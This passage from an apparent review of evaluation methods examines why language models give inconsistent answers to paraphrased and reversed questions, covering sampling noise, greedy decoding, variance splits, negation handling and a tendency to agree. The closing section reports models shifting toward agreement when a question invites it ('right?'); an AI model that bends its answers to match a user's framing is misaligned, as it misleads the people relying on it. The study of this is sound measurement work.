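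The four wordings should be templates that work for every item, such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it the case that...?" If each item has its own paraphrases, the tester can't separate the general effect of a wording from its effect on a particular item. Messing adds that all versions must keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method, or they may not measure the same thing.

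The tester scores each answer 1 if it implies that the original claim is true and 0 if it implies that the claim is false. "Yes" to the original question and "no" to its reverse both score 1. A perfectly consistent model therefore has the same score in every cell for an item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of test scores into variance between questions and variance between runs of the same question. The crossed design adds variance components for wording and polarity, and for how much their effects differ between items.

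These components correspond to the disagreement rates. For a given item and polarity, same-prompt disagreement is twice the variance between runs, and the average excess disagreement between two randomly chosen wordings is twice the variance between wordings. Variance between items is not inconsistency, because some claims are true and others are false.

The polarity results can also distinguish a preference for "yes" from a failure to notice "not". A model that prefers "yes" scores higher on the original questions than on the reversed ones, whether the claims are true or false. A model that ignores "not" scores higher on the original questions when the claims are true and lower when they are false, so its average difference is close to zero.

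The main hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase inconsistency is only sampling noise | No excess between wordings |
| Reversal inconsistency is only sampling noise | No excess between polarities |
| Reversal inconsistency is only paraphrase sensitivity | Excess between polarities no larger than between matched wordings |
| Reversal inconsistency is only trouble with negation | Similar excess for double negations; little for reversals without negation words |
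| Paraphrase and reversal inconsistency share a specific cause | The two excesses correlate across items with similar same-prompt disagreement, and a remedy for one reduces both |
| Paraphrase and reversal inconsistency have separate causes | Both excesses are positive but weakly correlated, and each needs its own remedy |

No experiment will measure an excess of exactly zero, so the tester should decide in advance how small an excess counts as none. The tester also has to examine the individual items, because different effects can produce the same average. An average excess of 0.01 could mean that a new wording shifts the chance of a "yes" by 0.1 on every item, or that it completely reverses the answer to one item in a hundred and doesn't affect the rest.

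## Is paraphrase inconsistency only sampling noise?

Sampling noise explains part of paraphrase inconsistency but not all of it, and the proportion varies greatly between models and questions. The simplest evidence that wording matters comes from tests at temperature 0. Flouro and Chadwick build an argument on such tests:

1. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise.
2. Under greedy decoding, a model still gives different answers to paraphrases of one question.
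3. The differences therefore come from the model's internal structure.

Their evidence is that Qwen3-0.6B gave its most common response to an average of only 23.8% of a question's paraphrases. In two smaller tests, each with 50 questions and ten paraphrases per question, the figure was 29.6% for school mathematics and 44.0% for factual questions.

The first premise isn't quite true, because rounding errors remain at temperature 0. In tests by Xin and colleagues, these errors changed one model's final answer on 2.5% of school mathematics problems, about as often as rewording changed GPT-4.1's results in the study by Faghih and colleagues. When changes are this rare, a tester has to repeat the prompts even at temperature 0 to know whether the wording caused them. Rounding can't explain Qwen3-0.6B's far greater disagreement, but some of that disagreement may be superficial, since Flouro and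 Chadwick report that the model's responses to the mathematics problems varied in format.

If neither random draws nor rounding changed the response, the new wording must have changed the model's probabilities. Flouro and Chadwick go further and attribute the inconsistency to redundant pathways inside the model. When they removed 32% of its parameters while training it to imitate a larger model, the share of matching responses rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. But they measured only the model's outputs, not its pathways, and on factual questions the share fell from 44.0% to 23.2%.

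### Near-ties at temperature 0

The argument also doesn't show how large the effect of wording is, since a tiny shift in the probabilities can reverse the greedy answer when the top two answers are nearly tied. The table compares such a near-tie with two other invented cases, using the earlier formulas for excess disagreement.

| Chance of "yes" to each wording | Greedy answers | Disagreement between wordings when sampled | Average same-prompt disagreement | Excess |
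|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.48 | Differ | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | Differ | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | Same | 0.455 | 0.295 | 0.16 |

Greedy decoding doesn't distinguish between the first two cases, although excess disagreement is about 500 times as large in the second. It can also miss a real effect. In the last row, rewording lowers the probability of "yes" by 40 percentage points, but "yes" is still the more likely answer, so the greedy answer doesn't change.

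When a model reasons at length, rewording the prompt can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks early on, and so change the rest of its reasoning, much as a new random seed would. If a model solves a problem in 70% of sampled runs, this effect alone might lead greedy decoding to solve it under about seven of ten paraphrases. The tester would need to sample several runs of each paraphrase to check whether this explains the inconsistency.

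Scores that keep only each prompt's leading answer have the same weakness. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* counts leading answers, and other studies calculate their entropy. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) points out that this entropy is the same whether two opposite answers are certain or uncertain. The paper instead uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the full probability distributions.

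### Splitting the variance

To measure the size of the wording effect, a tester can split the total variance in the answers into parts due to items, wordings and runs. Let p_iw be the chance that the model answers item i correctly under wording w, and let p̄_i be its average over the wordings. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = Var(p̄_i) + average over items of Var(p_iw) + average of p_iw(1 − p_iw)

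The three terms are the variance between items, between wordings of an item, and between runs of a wording. For the near-tie between 0.52 and 0.48, the variance between wordings is 0.0004 and the variance between runs is 0.2496. Under greedy decoding, the same item has a variance of 0.25 between wordings and none between runs. Greedy decoding therefore moves the noise into the wording term and leaves the item's total variance at 0.25.

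The version with two parts, items and wordings, comes from Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* They define paraphrastic consistency as the chance that a model is right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

P_C = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ)

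and θ(1 − θ) is the variance within that problem. A consistency of 0.9 therefore means an average variance within problems of 0.05. Dividing this by the total variance gives the proportion attributable to paraphrasing.

The researchers collected 7,782 human-written, hand-checked paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. One problem asks whether learning that a bowling ball fell into the gutter makes a strike more or less likely. RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained to choose between two labels, had a consistency of 86% to 92% and an accuracy of 78% to 88%, depending on the dataset. Based on these figures, paraphrasing accounted for about 37% to 45% of the variance in correctness.

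Random sampling can't explain this result, because a classifier like RoBERTa doesn't sample its answers. Near-ties between labels still might, because the classifier reports only its top label. Srikanth and colleagues' choice of problems provides some evidence on this. They spread the problems evenly over RoBERTa's confidence in the right label, from very low to very high. On this sample, RoBERTa got one of two paraphrases right and the other wrong 24% to 30% of the time. When they reweighted the problems to match the confidence levels in an ordinary test, the rate fell to between 8% and 14%.

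Changes were therefore much rarer on the problems that make up most of an ordinary test, which RoBERTa usually answers correctly and with high confidence. This fits the near-tie explanation but doesn't prove it, because the even sample contained more problems that RoBERTa answered wrongly with high confidence, as well as more near-ties.

The two-part split works for a classifier, but for a chat model that samples its answers, it counts variation between runs as an effect of wording. The shares reported by Romanou and colleagues have the same limitation. The wording term also depends on who writes the paraphrases. RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four datasets.

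### Splitting the entropy

Entropy allows a similar split and needs no right answers. The tester pools a model's answers to all wordings of a question and calculates their entropy, which has two parts:

H(pooled answers) = average H(answers to one wording) + divergence between wordings

The first part measures how undecided the model is when the wording stays fixed. The second part is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / p̄ᵢ) over the wordings. Here pᵢ is the chance of answer i under one wording, and p̄ᵢ is its average chance across all wordings. The divergence is zero only if every wording produces the same distribution of answers.

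| Chance of "yes" to each wording | Pooled entropy (bits) | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.811 | 0.640 | 0.172 |

The first two cases have the same pooled entropy for opposite reasons. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) found both patterns in real models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions, and presented every scenario in six forms, using three question templates and both orders of the actions. They sampled five or ten answers to each form at temperature 1.

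In 687 of the scenarios, one action was clearly right, such as stopping for a pedestrian. Six of the smallest models still had high pooled entropy on these. Three OpenAI models, including text-ada-001, were fairly certain under each form but changed their answers between forms, so their entropy came mainly from rewording. Google's flan-t5-small and two small BLOOMZ models were uncertain under every form and changed little between them, so their entropy came mainly from sampling noise.

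However, the six forms aren't paraphrases in the sense used here. Scherrer and colleagues read the OpenAI models' responses and traced the changes to the order of the actions and to differences between the templates. Small samples also create some divergence by chance. If a model chose at random under all six forms, five answers to each would give an apparent divergence of about 0.14 bits. This is well below the researchers' inconsistency threshold of 0.4, so sampling noise can't explain the OpenAI results.

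### Studies with repeated runs

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, applying the same consistency score to both kinds of variation. They asked eight models questions from TruthfulQA, first in four paraphrases and then in the original wording at a range of temperatures. Another model judged whether each pair of answers meant the same thing.

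All eight models were less consistent across paraphrases than across temperatures, but the gap varied widely. For text-davinci-003, 46.1% of answer pairs disagreed across paraphrases and 17.9% across temperatures. For Llama 2-13B, the figures were 79.3% and 76.4%. If disagreement across temperatures were a proper baseline for sampling noise, noise would account for about two-fifths of text-davinci-003's disagreement across paraphrases and nearly all of Llama 2-13B's.

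Sampling at different temperatures isn't quite a proper baseline, because changing the temperature also changes the answer probabilities. Answers vary less at low temperatures, so the baseline is too low if the paraphrases ran at a higher temperature. Still, the comparison by Raj and colleagues suggests that the same paraphrase inconsistency figure can mean very different things for two models.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* has a much better baseline, with 100 runs of each of ten prompts on 12 models. Each prompt was a request for uses for a plastic bottle. The researchers counted the ideas in each reply and used an automatic scorer to rate the ideas' originality from 1 to 5.

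| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Remainder (prompts that affect models differently) | 12.1% | 10.8% |

The prompt therefore matters either over three times as much as repeated runs or about an eighth as much, depending on the outcome. But these shares are weak evidence about paraphrases, because five of the prompts use a distinct strategy, such as giving an example or telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. Three others change the format, reorder the instructions or add typos.

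Only one prompt is meant to reword the baseline, and it does so loosely. The baseline asks for "all kinds of things you could do with a plastic bottle", while the rewording asks for ideas that "go beyond typical uses". The rewording raised the average originality of all 12 models, by 0.06 to 0.21 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 3.50 to 3.71, with a standard deviation between runs of less than 0.1 for each prompt. This shift is too large to be sampling noise, but the change in meaning could explain it. The prompt with typing errors kept the original request and changed no model's average by more than 0.05.

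To compare the two sources of variation, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions with fixed answer options from an international survey of values. One question asked how important God is in the respondent's life on a scale from 1 to 10. To measure variation between runs, they used one prompt with ten random seeds. To measure the effect of wording, they asked each question once after each of 30 introductions, which varied in tone and persona, from "an average person" to "a world citizen". The questions stayed the same, so the introductions are added context and not paraphrases.

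The two measurements are hard to compare because they used different temperatures. The nine open-weight models answered the repeated questions at temperature 1 and the questions with the 30 introductions at temperature 0. Phi3-Mini's answers to a question about happiness varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.57 on a four-point scale, but were identical after all 30 introductions. Either the introductions had no effect, or greedy decoding hid the effect they had.

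Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer to each question in every run, but only because the researchers used deterministic settings. Its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable changed with 25 of the 29 other introductions. Without a valid baseline for variation between runs, we can't tell how much of that change was noise.

GPT-4o-mini's results are still informative because it ran at its default temperature in both measurements. It gave the same answer all ten times to a question about whether most people can be trusted, but its answers across the 30 introductions had a standard deviation of 0.43. For a question with two options, that means about seven of the 30 answers differed from the rest. However, ten repeats are too few to rule out sampling noise. If the rarer answer had a 7-in-30 chance after every introduction, all ten repeats would still give the more common answer 7%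 of the time.

The Mistral-7B results are stronger evidence. At temperature 1, the model gave the same answer to the happiness question with all ten seeds. That answer's probability was likely above 0.74, since a lower probability would produce ten identical answers less than 5% of the time. After at least one other introduction, greedy decoding chose a different answer, so the original answer's probability must have fallen to 0.5 or below. A near-tie between answers can't explain a drop that large. The questions about trust and national pride show the same pattern.

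### Reusing the same random draws

A tester can also remove much of the sampling noise without lowering the temperature, by giving both wordings the same random draws. de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, do this with a method called the Gumbel trick. The decoder adds a random number gᵢ to the logarithm of each token's probability and chooses the token with the largest total:

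chosen token = the i that maximises log pᵢ + gᵢ

If the numbers come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. With fresh numbers for each prompt, this is ordinary sampling. Reusing the numbers leaves each prompt's own distribution unchanged but makes the two choices more likely to match. If the tokens have probabilities pᵢ after one wording and qᵢ after the other, the chance that both produce token k is

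1 / (1 + Σ max(pᵢ / pₖ, qᵢ / qₖ))

where the sum covers every token except k. In the near-tie between 0.52 and 0.48, this gives 0.48 for "yes" and 0.48 for "no". The wordings therefore disagree 4% of the time, compared with about 50% for independent draws. With only two options, the disagreement always equals the difference between the two chances of a "yes", |p − q|. No method can reduce it further without changing the probabilities, so what remains is due to wording.

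Full replies are harder to match than single tokens, because similar replies often use the same word at different positions. The researchers therefore developed a version that carries forward a rescaled random number for each token until the model uses that token. They tested it on 300 requests from Alpaca, a set of instructions for chat models, each paired with a rewording by GPT-4o mini. A separate model scored each pair of replies for similarity in meaning.

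They also tried to reduce the effect of wording directly by combining the model's next-token probabilities across several rewordings of a request and sampling from the result.

| Model | Independent draws | Combined wordings only | Shared draws only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 86.3 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 85.6 | 86.9 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| Mistral | 72.0 | 72.3 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
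| Llama 3 Base | 71.2 | 71.5 | 80.1 | 82.0 |

Since sharing the draws doesn't change how either prompt's replies are distributed, the rise in similarity shows that part of the original difference was sampling noise. The rise was largest for Mistral and Llama 3 Base, which were not trained as chat assistants. For all four models, sharing the draws raised similarity more than combining the wordings did.

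That doesn't prove that noise was the larger cause, because neither method fully removes the variation it targets. Combining a few rewordings leaves some effect of wording, and shared draws lose much of their benefit once two replies diverge. The scores also measure similarity between open-ended replies, which can differ without contradicting each other.

When de Mijolla and colleagues varied the temperature, replies to paraphrases were most similar under greedy decoding. This limits how far near-ties can explain the differences at temperature 0. When a rewording tips a near-tie, greedy decoding produces different replies every time, while sampling with shared random draws usually produces the same reply. If near-ties had dominated the test, replies should therefore have been less similar under greedy decoding than under sampling.

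## Is reversal inconsistency only paraphrase sensitivity or trouble with negation?

Reversing a question usually makes a model contradict itself more than rewording it does, so paraphrase sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. Trouble with negation accounts for part of the difference, but some models also contradict themselves when neither version of the question contains a negation. The most direct evidence comes from three small models. Larger and newer models make few errors on simple reversals.

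### Is PRIN separate from the other two scores?

Ahn and Yin argue that PRIN, their score for conflict between a model's lists of correct and incorrect options, measures a separate kind of inconsistency. In their tests, PRIN stays about the same when they repeat or reword the prompts, and it doesn't rise with their scores for inconsistency across repeated runs or across paraphrases.

They ran the original prompts five times on each of six models and three question sets. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of the PRIN score across runs was at most 0.77 points. They then replaced "correct" with "right" and, separately, with "appropriate", and changed the reverse prompt to match. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, the three scores differed by less than five points.

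The contradictions therefore don't depend on the word "incorrect". But scores on single questions can vary a lot even when the average is stable, because random changes mostly cancel over thousands of questions. Suppose a model's score on each of the 2,985 MathQA questions were either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Its average would have a standard deviation of only 50 / √2,985 = 0.9 points. Mixtral's average on MathQA had a standard deviation of 0.62 points. If the questions vary independently, each question's score typically varied between runs by 0.62 × √2,985, or about 34 points.

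Mixtral is also the largest exception to the pattern of stable scores under rewording. Its MathQA score was 63.6 with "correct", 68.0 with "right" and 73.3 with "appropriate". Wording may not explain all of that rise, since the five repeated runs with "correct" averaged 67.1. The original 63.6 is more than five standard deviations below that average, so something besides random sampling probably differed between the original test and the repeated runs.

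The comparison with the other two kinds has more serious problems. On the MATH problems, Ahn and Yin calculated the distinct-answer score for five runs of the direct prompt and for five wordings of it. Llama-3 and Falcon scored low on both measures but high on PRIN. GPT-4 had the lowest PRIN score but scored higher than most of the open models on the other two measures.

Blank answers alone could produce this pattern. Two models might behave identically whenever they answer, each with a PRIN score of 40 and a distinct-answer score of 0.40, but one ignores the required format on half the questions, so the extraction step returns blanks. On those questions, five blanks count as one distinct answer, which gives a score of 0.20, and a pair of blanks gets the worst PRIN score, 100. That model's average distinct-answer score falls to 0.30 and its average PRIN score rises to 70, so it looks more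 consistent between runs and less consistent under reversal than the other model, although only their formatting differs. The blanks that Ahn and Yin found among the open models therefore undermine the conclusion that the kinds of inconsistency are unrelated.

Even without blanks, six models would be too few to establish or rule out a correlation. The paraphrase score also includes sampling noise, since a model unaffected by wording would give as many distinct answers to five wordings as to five repeats of the same wording. Subtracting the repeat score from the paraphrase score would better measure the effect of wording.

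Ahn and Yin could have made a more useful comparison with the answers they already had by applying the PRIN formula to the lists a model gave for "the correct ones" and "the right ones". This would show how much conflict a one-word paraphrase causes. If GPT-4 also scored about 39 on MathQA for that pair, the reversal would add no further conflict. A score near zero would show that reversal has a large effect of its own.

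### Three small models and 24 situations

Imel and Qi made that kind of comparison with probabilities instead of lists. They tested 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on their 24 two-outcome situations. There were four situations of each of six types:

| Type | Claim | Opposite claim |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | On | Off |
| Colour | Red | Blue |
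| Number | Even | Odd |
| Threshold | Below | At or above |
| Set | In the set | In the rest |
| Order | A before B | B before A |

In one situation, a sealed box holds a token that is either red or blue, so both claims can be stated without "not". The first version asks whether the token is red, gives a starting probability of 0.25, and lists four other participants' reports of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The opposite version asks whether the token is blue, gives a starting probability of 0.75, and lists reports of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. In half the tests, the prompt also includes an error-free record of the token's colour.

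The complement discrepancy and the paraphrase effect can be compared directly because each is the gap between two estimates of the same probability. If the model gives red a probability of q₀ and blue q₁, its second answer implies a probability of 1 − q₁ for red, and the discrepancy is the gap between q₀ and 1 − q₁. Imel and Qi collected 3,456 answers with greedy decoding and found that the discrepancy was two to ten times the paraphrase effect across all three models, with and without the record.

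When Qwen was given the record, its answers summed to exactly one on 215 of 288 pairs, but the other 73 pairs were badly wrong. The average discrepancy across all pairs was 0.17, so those 73 must have averaged about 0.67. That is close to giving the same answer to both claims when one should be near 1 and the other near 0. These failures came from the order, set and threshold situations. Llama was perfectly consistent on 210 of the 288 pairs. Gemma's discrepancies were spread across all six types and were larger with the record than without it.

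Greedy decoding can exaggerate small differences, so Imel and Qi also drew 80 answers to each prompt in six of the situations. They calculated two discrepancies. If X and Y are the answers to a claim and its opposite, then

mean-level discrepancy = |average X + average Y − 1|

single-draw discrepancy = average of |X + Y − 1|

Random variation raises only the single-draw figure, so the mean-level figure can never be larger. In the earlier example of answers split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, the single-draw figure is 0.3 and the mean-level figure is zero. If sampling noise explained the models' contradictions, their mean-level figure should also have fallen towards zero.

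Sampling noise accounted for little of the discrepancy. When Llama was given the record, the mean-level discrepancy was 0.168 and the single-draw discrepancy was 0.184, so noise added less than a tenth. The two figures were the same in the other five combinations of model and evidence. When Qwen was given the record, it gave the same answer on all 80 draws of each prompt.

The draws used a temperature of 0.2, which suppresses most variation. In a choice between two answers, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at temperature 1 become 0.88 and 0.12 at 0.2. The test therefore shows that the contradictions persist when answers are nearly deterministic, but it doesn't show how large they would be at temperature 1.

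Also, only the reversal changes the numbers in the prompt, so a model that gave extra weight to high numbers would fail the test even if it understood "red" and "blue". And each claim had only one paraphrase, so a more drastic rewording might have had a larger effect. Still, a gap of two to ten times is large, and it is hard to see how ordinary sensitivity to wording could make Qwen perfectly consistent on most pairs and almost totally contradictory on the rest.

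### Older models, newer models and people

*Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in models' political opinions and also measured how consistent people are. The researchers asked models whether they agreed with 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement. Native speakers wrote a negation by adding "not", and an opposite by changing the main verb or adjective, such as "raise" to "lower". The researchers drew 30 answers to each prompt, which limits the influence of sampling noise. Six students also answered 50 of the statements in all four forms.

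The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two sets of answers match with how often they would match by chance. A perfectly consistent respondent scores 1 on paraphrases and, if it agrees with half the statements, −1 on negations and opposites.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
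| Flan-T5 11B | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but was far less consistent on both kinds of reversal. It was also much better than Llama 2 13B on paraphrases but no better on negations, which would be surprising if paraphrase sensitivity and trouble with negation were the same problem.

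Like the models, the students were less consistent on reversals than on paraphrases, so the statements themselves probably account for some of the gap between the models' scores and −1. For example, someone who wants taxes to stay as they are will reject both "raise taxes" and "lower taxes" without contradiction.

In forecasting tests from 2023, reversal led to more inconsistency than paraphrasing in GPT-3.5, but not in GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues asked both models for the probabilities of future events, using 175 questions with their negations and 104 questions with three paraphrases each. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 had strong discrepancies (above 0.2) on 52.6% of the negated pairs and 30.8% of the paraphrased questions. The rate was higher for negated pairs even though the paraphrase figure uses the largest gap among four wordings, which gives it more chances to exceed 0.2. GPT-4's rates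 were 10.9% for negated pairs and 12.5% for paraphrased questions, so its results give no sign that reversal adds anything to paraphrase sensitivity.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to address trouble with negation by telling the model to write out the opposite question before answering and to make sure that the two probabilities summed to one. The table shows the share of strong discrepancies before and after this change.

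| Model and temperature | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 0 | 52.6% → 37.1% | 30.8% → 41.3% |
| GPT-3.5, 0.5 | 58.9% → 36.0% | 22.1% → 26.0% |
| GPT-4, 0 | 10.9% → 2.9% | 12.5% → 17.3% |
| GPT-4, 0.5 | 8.6% → 4.6% | 14.4% → 9.6% |

The remedy reduced negation failures in all four tests but increased paraphrase failures in three of them. Both changes in GPT-4's paraphrase results were small, at five questions out of 104 each. The cautious conclusion is that the remedy didn't help with paraphrases. This is limited evidence that the two kinds of failure have separate causes, because the instruction showed the model both questions and told it how the answers must be related. That could remove the contradiction without changing how the model understands "not".

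More recent work supports the same conclusion for yes/no questions. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, replaced words with synonyms or antonyms in questions to several open and commercial models. The models were particularly vulnerable to antonyms. The comparison is nearly matched because both changes substitute one word for another and neither needs a "not", but it assumes each antonym is an exact opposite.

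### How much does negation explain?

Ahn and Yin attribute PRIN to difficulty with negation. They compared six models' average PRIN scores with their error rates on CondaQA, a reading test about the meaning of negated passages, and found a correlation of 0.67. They say this "confirms" the link, which is too strong. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.96, so the data are compatible with no correlation. A weak model would also tend to do badly on both tests for reasons unrelated to negation.

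Imel and Qi tested whether trouble with negation explains the inconsistency by replacing "the token is blue" with "the token is not red". The explicit negation increased the discrepancy for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma. Without the record, most situations changed by less than 0.15. Negation can't be responsible for contradictions between "red" and "blue", since neither wording contains a negation.

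Results on the political statements were similar for older models. Averaged over the six models that Ceron and colleagues tested, kappa was almost the same for negations with "not" (−0.25) as for opposites without it (−0.24).

A sharper test adds negations without reversing the answer. Gu and Chen's benchmark, CRTBench, does this with double negation and with the contrapositive, which swaps and negates the two halves of an "if" statement. For example, "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The two statements are equivalent, so replacing one with the other doesn't change the correct answer. The table shows how often each model answered both the original and the changed question correctly.

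| Model | Passive voice | Answer-reversing negation | Double negation | Contrapositive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.7% | 94.6% | 84.6% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 98.0% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.0% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 98.6% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 98.6% |

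With default settings, GPT-5.4-mini scored about four percentage points lower when the answer was reversed than when only the grammar changed. The contrapositive lowered its score by 26 points, although the answer stayed the same. Every model in the table did better on answer-reversing negation than on double negation, and Claude and Gemini also did better on reversed questions than on passive ones. On these questions, the logical form of the prompt matters more than whether the answer reverses.

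However, the contrapositive adds a step besides negation, because the model must also work out that if a wet ground is the only way for it to be raining, rain implies a wet ground. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on contrapositives from 72.4% to 94.5%, which suggests that this extra step was the main difficulty. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt barely raised its consistency across whole families of questions, from 60.3% to 61.7%. The scores don't show whether the model contradicted itself or answered "Cannot be determined".

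The category labels need some care. One example in the "answer-reversing" column pairs the question of whether an animal that is a mammal is "necessarily a dog" with the question of whether "we can rule out" that it is a dog. The right answer to both is "No", so the answer doesn't reverse. In the nested-negation category, the answer-reversing version adds a third negation to the doubly negated question about whether cats are mammals.

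In that category, GPT-5.4 with default settings made a mistake in 25 of the 50 families. It failed only five answer-reversing pairs and four passive pairs across the whole benchmark, so at least 16 of the 25 failures must involve the double negation or the contrapositive. In the published example, both of these have two negations, since the contrapositive asks whether a claim that cats are "not mammals" would be "incorrect". If the other families follow that pattern, GPT-5.4 failed on two negations in at least 16 families but, strangely, on three negations in at most five.

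A model that treated any number of negations as a single "not" would produce this pattern, getting three right and two wrong. Neither of the simple explanations predicts it, because three negations should be harder than two if each one added difficulty, and two should be easy if the problem were reversing the answer. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score in this category from 50% to 94%, so the model can work out the answer if it takes the negations one at a time.

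### Why confident models repeat themselves

Adding "not" to an open question can cause a failure that looks unlike sampling or paraphrase inconsistency. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* found that models were more likely to repeat "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" when they were more confident in the original answer. If reversal failures were only another form of sampling or paraphrase inconsistency, they should be rarest when the model is most confident. Two runs seldom disagree when one answer has nearly all the probability, and a small change in wording has little effect on a confident answer.

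The researchers looked inside four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to trace how "not" affects the components that retrieve the answer. When the model successfully changes its answer, the negation weakens the retrieval of "Madrid" and strengthens other parts of the model that favour cities in general and a few, such as Paris, in particular. The researchers also measured how much of one retrieving component's attention goes to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". The negation cut this share from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated itself.

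So the "not" affected the model's computation in the failed cases, but too weakly to change its original answer. Strengthening the negation's effect on the relevant components changed the answer in about 42% of those cases, which is good evidence that the components contribute to the failure, though more than half the failures remained.

The same mechanism explains a second pattern. Models tend to favour one answer for negated questions of a given type, and they repeat themselves more often when that answer is the one they should avoid. A model that worked out what to exclude and then chose among the rest wouldn't show this pattern.

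The researchers then trained Gemma to make a larger correction when it was more confident in its original answer. On questions from the dataset used in training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. On five other datasets it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original questions hardly changed. They didn't test whether the training also reduced paraphrase inconsistency or conflicts between lists of correct and incorrect options. Such a test would show whether weak suppression of the original answer causes reversal failures in general or only failures under negation.

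### A pull towards agreement

A model that prefers "yes", like Qwen3-0.6B in the earlier test, contradicts itself on reversed questions but looks consistent on paraphrases, because a paraphrase should get the same answer as the original. Such a preference could account for much of the gap between paraphrases and reversals in the political test. If a model agreed with 90% of the statements and 90% of their negations, its kappa for negation couldn't fall below −0.11. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B scored −0.10 and −0.11. Ceron and colleagues report that all the models except Llama 2 7B tended to agree with the statements they answered reliably.

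Not every study finds such a preference. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models about legal texts in several ways, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing.

The published counts don't support that conclusion well. For the "disagree" questions, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option, "void", in a neutral version. But "no, I don't disagree" means "valid", the first option. Comparing the two yes/no questions avoids this problem. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of them for each text, so its "yes" answers should add up to 3,394, the number of English questions.

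| Model | "Yes" to "agree" | "Yes" to "disagree" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

Four of the five totals are too high. Llama 3.3 70B must have said "yes" to both questions on at least 1,020 texts, or 30% of them, and Mistral on at least 682. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma might have overlooked the "dis" in "disagree", since they said "yes" to most questions of both types. That mistake can't explain the answers from Mistral and Llama 3.3 70B, which said "yes" far more often to "disagree" than to "agree". GPT-4o's total is close to correct, but it could still have contradicted itself if it said "yes" to both questions about as often as it said "no" to both.

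How the question invites agreement also matters. Takayama and colleagues found that many models said "yes" more often when the question included an expression seeking agreement, and that some of these tendencies existed before the models were trained as assistants. The effect varies by model and expression. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on statements ending in "right?" or "maybe?". In one version of the test, 103 of them agreed more often after "maybe?", with an average increase of 27 percentage points across all 106. Thirty-five agreed significantly less often after "right?" than when asked a neutral question. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often after "right?" and 14 points more often after "maybe?".

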